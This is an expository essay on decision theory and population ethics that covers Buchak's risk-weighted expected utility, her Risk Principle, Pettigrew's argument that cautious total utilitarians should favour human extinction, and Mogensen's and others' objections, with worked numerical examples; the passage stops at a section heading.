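# Andreas Mogensen on respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future

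## Choosing for people whose attitude to risk is unknown

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respect for other people's attitudes to risk does not oblige those alive now to be very cautious in choices that mainly affect future generations. The way of adding up risks that such respect supports makes sense only if the same people will exist whatever happens, and nobody can assume that about the long-run future.

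Andreas Mogensen is a moral philosopher at Oxford and was a senior research fellow at the university's Global Priorities Institute. The institute published Mogensen's working paper "Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future" in December 2022 as number 20-2022 in its series, and the philosophy journal *Noûs* published the final version in 2024.

The paper replies to Lara Buchak and Richard Pettigrew. Buchak had argued that choices affecting future people, such as climate policy, call for great caution. Pettigrew then argued that such caution should lead total utilitarians, who hold that an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, to prefer human extinction to survival. Pettigrew's target is an argument from total utilitarianism to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important factor in the value of our options. Mogensen is not inclined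 towards consequentialism, the class of moral views, including total utilitarianism, on which the value of outcomes alone determines what we ought to choose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that promotes doing good through one's career, Mogensen expressed sympathy for the view that we have moral reasons to keep promises and respect rights, as well as to bring about good results.

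The relevant risk attitudes are those of the people a choice affects, most of whom are not yet born. The present public's attitudes to risk are relevant only as possible evidence of what those people's attitudes will be, and Buchak thinks they are poor evidence.

### How a risk function works

On the orthodox view in decision theory, a person facing uncertain outcomes should maximise expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome (how much the person values it) by its probability and adding up the results. Buchak thinks this leaves out attitudes to risk. Two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is but disagree about how far a good chance of a fine outcome makes up for a small chance of disaster, and Buchak holds that both can be rational.

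Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, redescribes a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements on it. Order the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and write pₖ for the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as xₖ. The risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of the gamble is then:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

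The utility of the worst possible outcome counts in full. Each further gain in utility is weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much and r is the risk function. The function never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, worse outcomes get more weight than they do in expected utility. With r(p) = p², for example, a gain with probability one half gets a weight of one quarter. Buchak calls a person with a convex risk function risk-avoidant.

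The usual illustration is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The prize depends on which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn. The last two columns of the table assume that the chooser's welfare equals the square root of the prize in millions of dollars, so $1 million gives a welfare of 1 and $5 million gives about 2.24.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Expected utility | REU with r(p) = p² |
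|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $5m | $0 | 1.114 | 0.992 |
| B | $1m | $1m | $1m | 1 | 1 |
| C | $0 | $5m | $0 | 0.224 | 0.022 |
| D | $0 | $1m | $1m | 0.11 | 0.012 |

People tend to prefer B to A and also C to D. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both preferences consistent with maximising expected utility. Within each pair, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same, so only the last eleven tickets can make a difference. On those eleven, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers B to A must also prefer D to C.

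The pattern appears with r(p) = p². Gamble A guarantees nothing, so its value comes from two chances. The 0.99 chance of at least $1 million contributes 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801, and the 0.10 chance of the further step up to $5 million contributes 0.10² × 1.236, or about 0.012. The total is just below B's certain 1, because A's 0.01 chance of winning nothing lowers its value by about 0.020, more than the chance of the larger prize adds. The chance of winning anything is also 0.01 lower in D than in C, at 0.10 rather than 0.11, but so far from certainty this lowers D's value by only 0.002, and the larger prize adds much more than that.

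If welfare were proportional to money rather than to its square root, A would score 1.02 and beat B, and this particular risk function would no longer yield the Allais preferences. Howard Raiffa suggested long ago that expected utility theory can also explain these preferences if the outcomes include feelings such as regret. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have questioned whether REU captures them.

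Mogensen stresses that a risk-avoidant person can be reluctant to gamble even with a good whose every unit they value equally. This makes risk avoidance different from the diminishing value of money, with which it is easily confused. Most people would turn down an even chance of winning or losing a year's salary, and orthodox theory explains this by saying that a second salary would add less to their lives than the first. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives an example with fixed utilities. Someone assigns a utility of 10 to success as a musician, 1 to success as a lawyer and 0 to failure at either, and has a 10% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance in law. Music has the slightly higher expected utility, 1 to 0.99. If probabilities are weighted by r(p) = p², law is better by 0.98 to 0.1, and would still be better if success in music had a utility of 90.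 Someone who chooses law for this reason knows how much better the musician's life would be, but is unwilling to stake their only life on a small chance of it.

### The Risk Principle

If rational people can differ like this, anyone who chooses for somebody else needs to know whose attitude to risk to use. Buchak's answer is the Risk Principle, under which you should use the other person's risk attitude if you know it, and otherwise choose as though they had "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason".

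Buchak's main support for the default is a case about an injured shoulder. An acquaintance is in moderate pain, which is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would reduce the pain of a pulled muscle to mild. You might sensibly choose either for your own shoulder. For an acquaintance whose attitude to risk you don't know, Buchak thinks you should choose ice, and that you would be open to criticism for choosing heat even if it worked and even if the acquaintance would have chosen it too. But if a pulled muscle were very unlikely, heat would be the right choice.

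Buchak contrasts this with buying someone an ice cream without knowing which flavour they like. There we may guess, and learning that a slight majority prefers chocolate is reason enough to buy chocolate. But learning that a majority would accept the heat treatment is not reason enough to choose it if a sizeable minority would refuse, because caution is the default and there is no default flavour. Buchak's general thought is to "take only the risks that no one could reasonably reject".

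"Within reason" excludes the most extreme caution. Someone who never leaves the house for fear of an accident may be consistent, and so rational in decision theory's thin sense, but we would still call them unreasonable. The default function takes, at each probability, the lowest value of any reasonable person's risk function. Buchak offers a rough and openly speculative figure for this lower limit, suggesting that it is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but not much more than that. The better half gets weight r(0.5) and the worse half 1 − r(0.5), so r(0.5) = 1/6. A person at this limit would swap a sure thing for an even gamble only if they stood to gain more than five times what they stood to lose. Buchak grants that this is far more caution than most people show, though it is still much less extreme than maximin, the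 rule of looking only at the worst case.

Philosophers disagree about both parts of the principle. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, sorts the possible views into three. On a permissive view, you may apply any rational risk attitude when you choose for another person, including your own. On a required view, morality fixes one attitude for all such choices, regardless of the person's own. On a deferential view, you must follow the person's attitude, or your best estimate of it. The Risk Principle fits the deferential view when the person's attitude is known and the required view when it is not.

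Luc Bovens rejects the deferential part. *Concerns for the poorly off in ordering risky prospects* (Bovens 2015) holds that it is "perfectly reasonable" to choose more conservatively for other people than they would choose for themselves, even when their own choices would be rational and fully informed. A decision-maker may refuse to have a disaster happen "on my watch". *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, also by Bovens, applies the idea to childbirth. A 2016 study by Johnson and Rehavi found that obstetricians perform unscheduled caesareans more often on mothers who are not doctors than on mothers who are. Bovens suggests that the obstetrician carries out a fellow doctor's own decision but has to decide for everyone else, and a decent person finds it harder to lose a gamble with someone else's welfare. The study is weak evidence about motives because, as Bovens notes, the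 difference disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, which suggests that fees explain it. The moral claim does not depend on the study. It also does not support taking more risks with future people, because Bovens agrees with Buchak that we should err on the side of caution when the other person's attitude is unknown.

Thoma's own doubt about deference starts from Buchak's view that a risk attitude is a way of pursuing one's ends, separate from the ends themselves. If so, a decision-maker who uses a different reasonable attitude still pursues everything the person cares about, and it is harder to say what the decision-maker has failed to respect. Thoma compares this to the case of a shopper who always picks the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. Handing that shopper the right-hand one does not wrong them. Risk attitudes may be closer to a person's character than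 the shopper's habit is, but Thoma thinks this has to be shown.

### Why should caution be the default?

The other half of the principle is the one that matters for future generations. An obvious objection to it is that people could equally complain about too much caution. If the acquaintance turns out to have a spasm, they are left in moderate pain with an ice pack when heat would have cured it. Why does this complaint count for less than that of someone in intense pain from the heat?

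Buchak appeals to ordinary practice in reply. Suppose you drive a carpool and find that the seatbelts in the back are broken. You would need everyone's permission to drive them in that car, but not to arrive late because you were fixing the belts, even if they would all rather have taken the ride. Buchak thinks we generally treat risk to others this way, but writes, "I do not know why there is an asymmetry here".

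Buchak's 2017 paper contains the beginnings of a justification for treating bad outcomes differently from missed good ones. Buchak argues that the chooser owes an explanation whenever things turn out worse than they would have under another choice, and that the explanation must be stronger the worse off the person is. "It might have been a spasm" sounds irresponsible to someone in intense pain, while "It might have been a pulled muscle" is a decent answer to someone in moderate pain. That seems right about the example, but the argument assumes that bad outcomes call for much more justification than missed good ones, which is what the objector wanted explained. Thoma also finds this asymmetry unjustified in the 2017 paper.

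People's actual behavior gives the default little support. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu of experiments in which people made risky choices for others. In some settings they were more cautious than when choosing for themselves, and in others they took more risk. This makes it harder to present the Risk Principle as a summary of settled practice, though it does not refute a claim about how people ought to choose. Thoma also reports an argument by Hecht that a gamble on behalf of someone very badly off can be permissible when it offers their only chance of a minimally decent life. In such a case, the cautious choice seems to need justification more than the gamble does.

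In the abstract of the *Jack Smart Lecture* (2026), given at the Australian National University on 30 July, Buchak grants that the principle "lacks justification" as it stands, and asks why, if you may not impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it, you may withhold from them a chance to gain just as much. Buchak proposes connecting choices for one person under risk with the distribution of benefits among many people. Thoma describes an earlier version of the idea, from 2021, in which a person's possible future selves are like the members of a society, and concern for the worst-off among them leads to cautious choices. In a talk to the Australasian Association of Philosophy three weeks before the lecture, Buchak (2026) presented the connection as a schema that covers both known and unknown risk attitudes and can be completed in several ways. The public abstracts do not give the schema's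 details.

Thoma raised two difficulties for the 2021 version. First, if concern for a person's worst-off possible self justifies caution, it is unclear why that concern should lapse once we learn that the person likes to take risks. Second, the argument may be circular, because the 2017 paper used the Risk Principle to argue that worse-off people should have priority, and the new account uses ideas about fair distribution to support the Risk Principle. Buchak now describes the two as supporting each other. That may satisfy someone who already finds both attractive, but critics who see no reason to favour the worse off in either setting have not yet been given one.

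### From one stranger to future generations

The Risk Principle covers choices for one person. Buchak extends it to future generations in a few steps, assuming that policy should give the interests of future people as much weight as those of present people, or nearly as much. She is concerned with people who will live within about the next 200 years, a far shorter period than longtermists have in mind.

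We do not know the risk attitudes of future people, so by the Risk Principle we should treat each of them as having the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Buchak considers two ways in which a small group can stand in for a larger one, and finds that neither lets people today stand in for their descendants. A small group may have authority to decide for the rest, as elected officials do, but future people have given nobody that authority. Or it may be a representative sample, as in a poll, but then we need grounds for thinking that it resembles the larger group in the relevant way, and Buchak sees no good reason to think that people so distant from us share our attitudes to risk. If we found evidence that they do, the Risk Principle would allow us to use it.

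That leaves present people, whose attitudes we may know and who may be more willing to take risks. One option is to take no risk that anyone in the whole group would refuse, which would make policy as cautious as the group's most cautious member. Buchak sees some merit in this but does not rely on it. Future people are at least as numerous as present people and bear the heavier losses if things go badly, so their preferences cannot count for less. The group's choice should therefore be no riskier than one that gives the preferences of present and future people equal weight. This leads to the Future Risk-Avoidance Principle, under which a decision whose largest effects fall on many future people should be very risk-avoidant and give much more than proportional weight to its worse consequences.

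Buchak illustrates the principle with a deliberately crude model of climate policy. An industrious policy allows any level of emissions and carries a 5% chance of drastic warming. A precautionary policy limits emissions and cuts the chance to 1%, but everyone gives up the benefits of unrestricted industry. The figures for a future person are as follows.

| Policy | Utility if drastic warming occurs | Utility if it does not | Expected utility | REU with r(p) = p^2.5 |
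|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious | −10,000 (5% chance) | 500 (95% chance) | −25 | about −764 |
| Precautionary | −10,000 (1% chance) | 0 (99% chance) | −100 | about −248 |

Expected utility favours the industrious policy, but the risk function r(p) = p^2.5 favours the precautionary one. This function gives the worst 5% of possibilities 12% of the weight and counts the worse half nearly five times as much as the better half, which puts it just inside Buchak's limit of reasonable caution. Even very mild risk avoidance is enough to reverse the order, since with these numbers a future person prefers the precautionary policy once the exponent passes about 1.2. Risk attitudes matter so much here because the climate gamble happens once and its bad outcome is far worse than the rest. Over a long series of small bets, good and bad luck average out, so cautious and bold people make much the same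 choices.

Present people lose less from drastic warming (1,000 rather than 10,000), and they prefer the industrious policy, which is better for each of them by 435 in expected utility. For each future person with the cautious attitude, the precautionary policy is better by about 516. So even if there were as many present people as future people, the future people's preference would be stronger, as Buchak's argument requires. This comparison assumes that we can work out how good a policy is for each person and then compare the results. How to combine the risks of many people is a difficult question of its own.

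The principle requires only limited precaution, so Buchak's view differs from the strong form of the Precautionary Principle, which calls for serious measures wherever we cannot rule out serious environmental harm. Maximin cannot rank the two policies in the example, because it compares only worst cases and both policies leave some chance of −10,000. The risk-weighted formula quantifies how much precaution is worth. By expected utility, a future person should prefer the industrious policy once its benefit if drastic warming does not occur exceeds about 421. With r(p) = p^2.5, that benefit has to exceed about 1,086.

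## Pettigrew's argument that caution favours extinction

Buchak applied caution to climate policy over the next two centuries. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies it to humanity's survival over a billion years. Longtermists usually argue that preventing extinction does more expected good than almost anything else, because so many good lives could follow. Pettigrew grants them total utilitarianism, counting only human pleasure and pain to keep the model simple, but replaces expected utility with REU. Pettigrew argues that consequentialism ranks outcomes but leaves open how to choose when we don't know which outcome an act will bring about. If a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally may reasonably prefer 49 new species for certain to an even chance of 100 or none, a donor may be cautious about total welfare in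 the same way.

The donor in Pettigrew's model can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the risk of extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness. The long happy future and the long miserable one each have ten billion people alive at any time for a billion years, or 10¹⁹ years of life. Pettigrew assumes that the worst suffering is as bad as the greatest happiness is good. The middling future covers everything from a long mediocre history to a shorter happy one.

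| Future | Utility | Starting probability | Contribution to expected utility | Contribution to REU with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10¹² | −1.5 × 10¹² |

The last two columns multiply each utility by its weight. In expected utility, the weight is the outcome's probability. In REU, it is r applied to the probability of getting an outcome at least that good, minus r applied to the probability of getting a better one. Summing these products gives the same total as adding up the weighted gains step by step.

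A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and divides that amount among the three other futures in proportion to their existing probabilities. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation does the reverse. Donating to the Happy Future Fund therefore makes the miserable future slightly more likely, but it raises the probability of the happy future by a hundred times as much. That ratio is favourable to longtermists, who defend it by pointing to the long rise in human welfare. Pettigrew was less generous in *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), an earlier post on a Cardiff University blog. He suggested that research on the safety of AI or nuclear technology might backfire, because people who imagine the worst uses of a technology in order to prevent them may show others how to carry them out.

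A gift to the Happy Future Fund has an expected utility equal to about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life. With r(p) = p^1.5, the order of the three options reverses. The gift to the Happy Future Fund then lowers the value of the future by about nine million units, and the gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about the same amount.

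The ranking reverses mostly because the weight of the happy future falls by a factor of more than 300, from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises by only 50%. With power functions of this kind, the reversal occurs once the exponent passes about 1.41, which is well within the caution that Buchak regards as reasonable. Someone with an exponent of 1.5 gives the worse half of the possibilities less than twice as much weight as the better half, and Buchak's limit is about five times as much.

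### Whose attitude to risk?

Pettigrew draws two arguments from the model. Both assume that REU is the correct decision theory and that the morally correct choice is the one it recommends. Both use the chooser's probabilities, provided these are reasonable, and the utilities that morality assigns to outcomes. They differ in whose risk function they use.

According to the argument from one's own attitude, each of us may use our own risk function if it is reasonable. For a moderately risk-avoidant person, supporting the Quiet End Foundation has the highest REU, so it is the correct choice. A donor who maximises expected utility should still support the Happy Future Fund.

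According to the argument from other people's attitudes, everyone must use a risk function that combines the attitudes of all the people the choice might affect, with extra weight for the risk-avoidant. Pettigrew expects this combined function to be cautious enough to favour extinction. If it is, even a donor who likes taking risks ought to support the Quiet End Foundation. Mogensen's objections concern only this argument, because it is the only one that rests on respect for others. Somebody could accept them all and still be persuaded by the argument from one's own attitude.

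Pettigrew supports the extra weight with a case about mountaineers. Eight hikers are roped together below a dangerous stretch of a snowy peak. If the leader falls there, the whole group will fall and suffer serious injuries. The weather is changing, and the leader has to decide whether to go on or turn back without time to consult anyone. All eight agree on the odds and on how good or bad each outcome would be, but the leader knows that three of them are cautious enough to want to turn back and that five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, despite the majority's preference.

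Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, expect many people to agree about the hikers, but they offer another explanation: the leader may have a duty not to expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. They compare a patient who agrees to a risky operation with a good expected result. Most of us would let the surgeon operate without first finding out the patient's attitude to risk, because the patient has consented. Under Pettigrew's principle the surgeon might have to refuse, because the patient could be very cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not commit themselves to the duty, and claim only that it fits common intuitions better. Their explanation has more trouble with a variant in which the leader knows that all eight hikers want to go on. Going on would then seem permissible, although nobody had actually consented, so the hikers'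 attitudes seem to matter unless known willingness counts as consent. But even this variant gives no reason to give cautious attitudes more weight than bold ones.

Pettigrew also thinks the Risk Principle needs several changes before it can cover a choice like the donor's:

- Inconclusive evidence should count. Buchak's default applies even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would refuse the risk. Pettigrew would lean towards caution without ignoring the evidence, and doubts that the one-in-a-million person could find fault with that.
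- A group's most cautious member should not have a veto. Someone can reasonably oppose nuclear power as too dangerous, but a government may still build nuclear power stations if most people accept the risk.
- The principle should apply only where somebody might come to harm. If Budapest would certainly make a very good holiday and Bucharest either a good or a wonderful one, you may choose Bucharest for yourself and a cautious friend.
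- If it is uncertain which people will exist, the chooser should combine the attitudes within each possible population and then combine the results, leaning towards caution both times.

Pettigrew leaves the exact method of combination open, but suggests a weighted average by way of illustration:

r_G(p) = λ₁r₁(p) + λ₂r₂(p) + … + λₙrₙ(p)

Here r_G is the group's risk function, and the weights λ sum to 1 and are larger for people with more convex risk functions. Suppose the three cautious hikers have r(p) = p² and the other five maximise expected utility. With equal weights, the group gives a weight of 0.41 to an even chance of reaching the summit. If each cautious hiker counts double, that weight falls to 0.36.

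This formula can work against the argument it is meant to illustrate. Suppose that 98% of the weight goes to people with r(p) = p² and 2% to people who maximise expected utility. The resulting function is more cautious about 50–50 gambles than p^1.5, the function that favoured extinction, but in Pettigrew's model it favours the Happy Future Fund. The squared functions reduce the one-in-100,000 chance of a happy future to almost nothing, so nearly all the weight that this chance keeps comes from the 2%, and that is enough to outweigh the miserable future. Averaging the exponents instead of the functions would favour the Quiet End Foundation again. Pettigrew is right that studies find most people to be risk-avoidant, but his conclusion also depends on how we combine their attitudes and on how they treat extremely small chances, which we can learn little about from their everyday choices.

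### How robust is the result?

Pettigrew tests the model by changing its numbers, always with power functions. The starting probability of extinction doesn't affect the ranking if the exponent is at least 1.5. This holds for both the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six and Pettigrew's one in a hundred. The size of the donation's effect on extinction doesn't affect the ranking either, as one would expect, because the donation scales the chances of the happy and the miserable future by the same factor, however large its effect.

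The balance between those two futures matters much more. Some people think that art, science and other achievements add value to a flourishing world, and that a miserable world contains nothing comparable that makes it worse. With an exponent of 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead as long as such goods multiply the value of the happy future by no more than 2.5, and with an exponent of 1.6 it stays ahead even if they multiply it by eight. The probability of misery also matters. At an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund regains the lead if the chance of the miserable future is less than about one in 24 million, instead of one in ten million, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three.

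Another defence of survival is that humanity's existence is good in itself, however people live, which would add value even to the miserable future. Pettigrew replies that we value human existence for what people can do with it, such as loving one another and making art, and that in the miserable future they never do these things. Appealing to people's wish for humanity to continue does not help either, because they want it to continue in a good way.

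Including other minds does not change the result much. Animals, artificial intelligences and simulated people could add a great deal of happiness to the good future, but as much suffering to the bad one. If all the utilities grow by the same factor, the options keep the same ranking. If the new minds would exist only in the long futures, the case for the Quiet End Foundation becomes stronger. Pettigrew adds that people may keep giving too little weight to non-human suffering. Human welfare has risen over the past few centuries while the welfare of farmed animals has plummeted, and artificial minds might fare as badly.

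In one test, both charities spend some of their money on improving the future as well as on changing the chance that there is one. This spending multiplies the probability of the happy future, relative to the miserable one, by 2n, and that of the middling future by n. Since the middling future has nearly all the probability, the chance of the happy future roughly doubles and the chance of the miserable one is divided by about n. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks above the Quiet End Foundation almost as soon as n exceeds 1. With an exponent of 1.7, it does so when n is nearly 5, and with an exponent of 2, the Quiet End Foundation still ranks higher at n = 9. For a moderately cautious donor, then, even a small improvement in the prospects of those who survive can make survival worth promoting.

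Pettigrew does not recommend acting on the argument. In the 2021 post, he sided with those who think it goes wrong somewhere. When he considers what to conclude at the end of the 2022 draft, he writes, "I confess, I don't know." In the version published in *The Monist* (2024), he is also agnostic about whether to accept the conclusion or give up either the consequentialism or the theory of value behind it. Mogensen reads the argument as a warning against setting priorities by combining results from population ethics and decision theory and following them wherever they lead.

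### Is extinction the cautious choice?

Even a donor who accepts the risk function and the utilities need not support the Quiet End Foundation. Extinction is attractive in the model because it removes the chance of a long miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that the donor could instead reduce that chance directly, by opposing possible causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. If two projects reduce the probability of misery by the same amount, everyone should prefer the one that shifts this probability to a future better than extinction, whatever their attitude to risk. Such work would also help people who are alive now.

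Pettigrew's numbers make this objection very strong. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 but lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. Any project with that same tiny chance of preventing misery would do better if it left people alive. The project wouldn't have to remove the threats for good to beat a reduction of one in a trillion, even if, as a defender of extinction could reply, the threats might return over a billion years and only extinction removes them permanently.

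Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. Voluntarily ending childbearing would require everyone to take part, as the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits. The other routes they consider are runaway use of fossil fuels, nuclear and biological weapons, and faster progress towards advanced AI that might kill everyone. Each of these could fail to end humanity and leave the survivors worse off. A hotter world without fossil fuels would be harder to live in, wars destroy the cooperation that progress depends on, and advanced AI might disempower humanity without wiping it out. In Pettigrew's model, if a route to extinction raised the chance of the miserable future by even one in a trillion, that would cancel out its benefit. We can't choose between earlier and later extinction, though Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that earlier extinction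 might be better if we could.

They concede to Pettigrew that REU can undermine a familiar reason for people who worry about suffering to delay extinction, which is that a surviving humanity could learn more about the future and perhaps prevent disasters elsewhere in the universe. Suppose there are two inhabited planets, ours and one nearby. There is a 30% chance that both civilisations become dystopias, each with a utility of −100, and a 70% chance that both become utopias, each with a utility of 100. An extinct planet has a utility of 0. With r(p) = p², letting one civilisation continue has an REU of −2, so a cautious chooser would prefer that it end. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology that would let it end both civilisations but has only a 50% chance of being feasible.

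| Choice | Possible results for the other planet | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| End now | Dystopia 30%, utopia 70% | −2 |
| Wait, then end | Dystopia 15%, extinct 50%, utopia 35% | −15.5 |

Waiting offers an even chance of replacing a gamble worth −2 with an outcome worth 0, but under REU it makes the prospect much worse. It halves the probabilities of both utopia and dystopia, yet the weight of utopia falls by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.1225, while the weight of dystopia falls by less than half, from 0.51 to 0.2775. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good reason to reject REU. It at least counts against a theory meant to capture sensible caution, because a chooser who finds a gamble unacceptable will pass up a free chance to prevent it.

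### Judging risks together

The value a cautious person assigns to a risk also depends on which other risks they consider with it. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson considers a policy that is equally likely to lower a population's welfare by one unit or raise it by two. With r(p) = p², the policy has a value of −1 + 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, so a planner should reject it. Two such independent policies are still unacceptable together, but three have a value of about 0.09. A planner who takes a long view and considers many public risks at once should therefore accept some that look too dangerous on their own.

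Besides a long view, this requires the risks to be largely independent, since three policies that all succeed or all fail together have a value of −0.75. The planner must also stick to the whole series, because someone who considers each policy afresh will reject every one. Finally, it must be possible to stop a policy that does harm. Stefánsson's example of one that proved hard to stop is Sweden's opening of state-funded schooling to private providers in the 1990s. Most experts now consider this policy harmful, but it has created a strong lobby that defends it.

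Stefánsson also argues that a single policy can become acceptable when the planner adds it to the risks that society faces anyway. This argument does not depend on sticking to a plan. In one example, a future that will probably be good but could turn out badly has a value of 62.03 without the policy and 62.27 with it.

Neither argument overturns the result against the Happy Future Fund in Pettigrew's model. The fate of humanity is a single enormous gamble, with no independent gambles of the same size alongside it, and Pettigrew's four outcomes already include everything else that will happen. Stefánsson, who does not discuss Pettigrew, also excludes risks of extinction, because a society that loses such a gamble cannot take any more. A planner who looks only two policies ahead might accept an even chance of extinction for a gain of two units, since those two policies are worth nothing to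 a cautious person anyway. A planner who looks a hundred policies ahead would refuse, because extinction would forfeit a very favourable series. On this reasoning, a longer view makes a cautious planner more anxious to avoid extinction, but only if the future is worth having by that planner's own risk function, which it is not in Pettigrew's model with an exponent of 1.5.

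## Two ways of combining risks to many people

Pettigrew's donor uses ex post aggregation, adding up everyone's welfare in each possible future and then applying one risk function to the totals. Ex ante aggregation first measures how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own risk function, and then combines the results across people. Mogensen argues that respect for other people's risk attitudes supports ex ante aggregation, and that total utilitarians cannot accept it. He assumes a fixed population in this first objection, with the same people in every possible outcome.

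The two methods give the same result for someone who adds up welfare and maximises expected utility, because both multiply each person's welfare in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the products. With a curved risk function, the weight of an outcome also depends on how it ranks among the others. One outcome can be the best for you, the worst for me and middling in total, so it gets a different weight in your calculation, in mine and in the one for total welfare.

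Mogensen's working paper illustrates this with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the risk function r(p) = p². Either each gets a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin flip decides which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. Ex post aggregation favours the flip, because total welfare will be 11 however the coin lands, against 10 for the certain option. Ex ante aggregation favours the certain option, because an even chance of 11 is worth only 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 to each person, or 5.5 in total, against 10. If Afryea and Beom-seok instead maximised expected utility, the flip would be worth 5.5 to each, and both methods would favour it by 11 to 10.

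The methods disagree because one person does well exactly when the other does badly. If the coin gave both people 11 or both people 0, both methods would value the flip at 5.5. In general, the methods agree when people share a risk function and their fortunes rise and fall together.

A total utilitarian must choose the flip, which is certain to produce more welfare. But other consequentialists could choose the sure thing because they think it is better for two people to have 5 each than for one to have 11 and the other nothing. To show a conflict with consequentialism in general, Mogensen needs an example in which the outcomes are equally good on those views too.

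### Gambles E and F

The example divides the Allais choices between two people, with the same lottery, the same square-root measure of welfare and r(p) = p².

| Gamble | Whose welfare | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea | $1m | $5m | $0 | 0.9925 |
| E | Beom-seok | $0 | $1m | $1m | 0.0121 |
| F | Afryea | $1m | $1m | $1m | 1 |
| F | Beom-seok | $0 | $5m | $0 | 0.0224 |
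| E or F | Total welfare | 1 | 3.24 | 1 | 1.0224 |

Both people prefer F, which gives Afryea gamble B instead of A and Beom-seok gamble C instead of D. Ex ante aggregation by simple addition therefore ranks F above E, with a total of 1.0224 against 1.0046. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F produce the same pair of prizes and differ at most in who gets which, so ex post aggregation values them equally.

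Nebel (2020) devised this two-person structure in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* and showed that the conflict arises for any decision theory that permits the Allais preferences. Simon Blessenohl had found a similar conflict when people have different risk attitudes. Nebel's version is more troubling for Buchak because it arises even when everyone has the same attitude.

Mogensen's argument then runs as follows:

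1. Each person has a better prospect under F. By Ex Ante Pareto, an option with a better prospect for every person is better overall, so any ex ante method that satisfies this condition ranks F above E.
2. Whichever ticket comes up, E and F lead to the same number of people at the same welfare levels. By Anonymity, their outcomes are equally good.
3. By a principle of weak dominance, someone who aims only at good outcomes should not strictly prefer one gamble to another that does at least as well in every state. Such a person has no reason to prefer F.
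4. Respect for risk attitudes does favour F, because both people would choose it for themselves. It is the only choice that can be justified to each of them.
5. The requirement to choose F must therefore come from something other than the value of outcomes, which is all that consequentialism recognises.

Utilitarians, egalitarians and those who give priority to the worse off can all accept Anonymity, because E and F have the same total welfare, inequality and lowest level of welfare in every state. The way to resist it is to say that more than welfare matters. In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) keeps a broadly consequentialist framework but lets the value of an outcome depend on people's risk attitudes as well as their welfare. If ticket 100 comes up, one person gets nothing under either gamble. Under E that person is Afryea, who did not want to run that risk, and under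 F it is Beom-seok, who did. On a view like Cibinel's, the outcome under E could be worse.

This weakens Mogensen's claim that only non-consequentialists can require F. But Cibinel proves that theories of this kind either fail to respect the value of welfare in an important way or give some people's welfare priority because of their attitude to risk, even in choices that involve no risk. Cibinel's *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes a different way out of Blessenohl's dilemma, based on the complaints that people could make about a choice. Neither proposal helps Pettigrew's argument, because total utilitarians hold that welfare is all that matters.

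Giving up weak dominance also has a drawback. In the coin flip, someone who adds up individual prospects prefers 5 each before they know how the coin will land, but prefers 11 and 0 once they know, whichever way it lands. So they should avoid finding out, even for free. Nebel describes a similar case in which turning over a napkin would reveal the answer, and regards this aversion to free information as a serious objection to ex ante aggregation, though not a decisive one. Mogensen can accept this, since the argument requires only that respect for risk attitudes supports ex ante aggregation, not that ex ante aggregation is the right way to choose.

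### Why respect favours F

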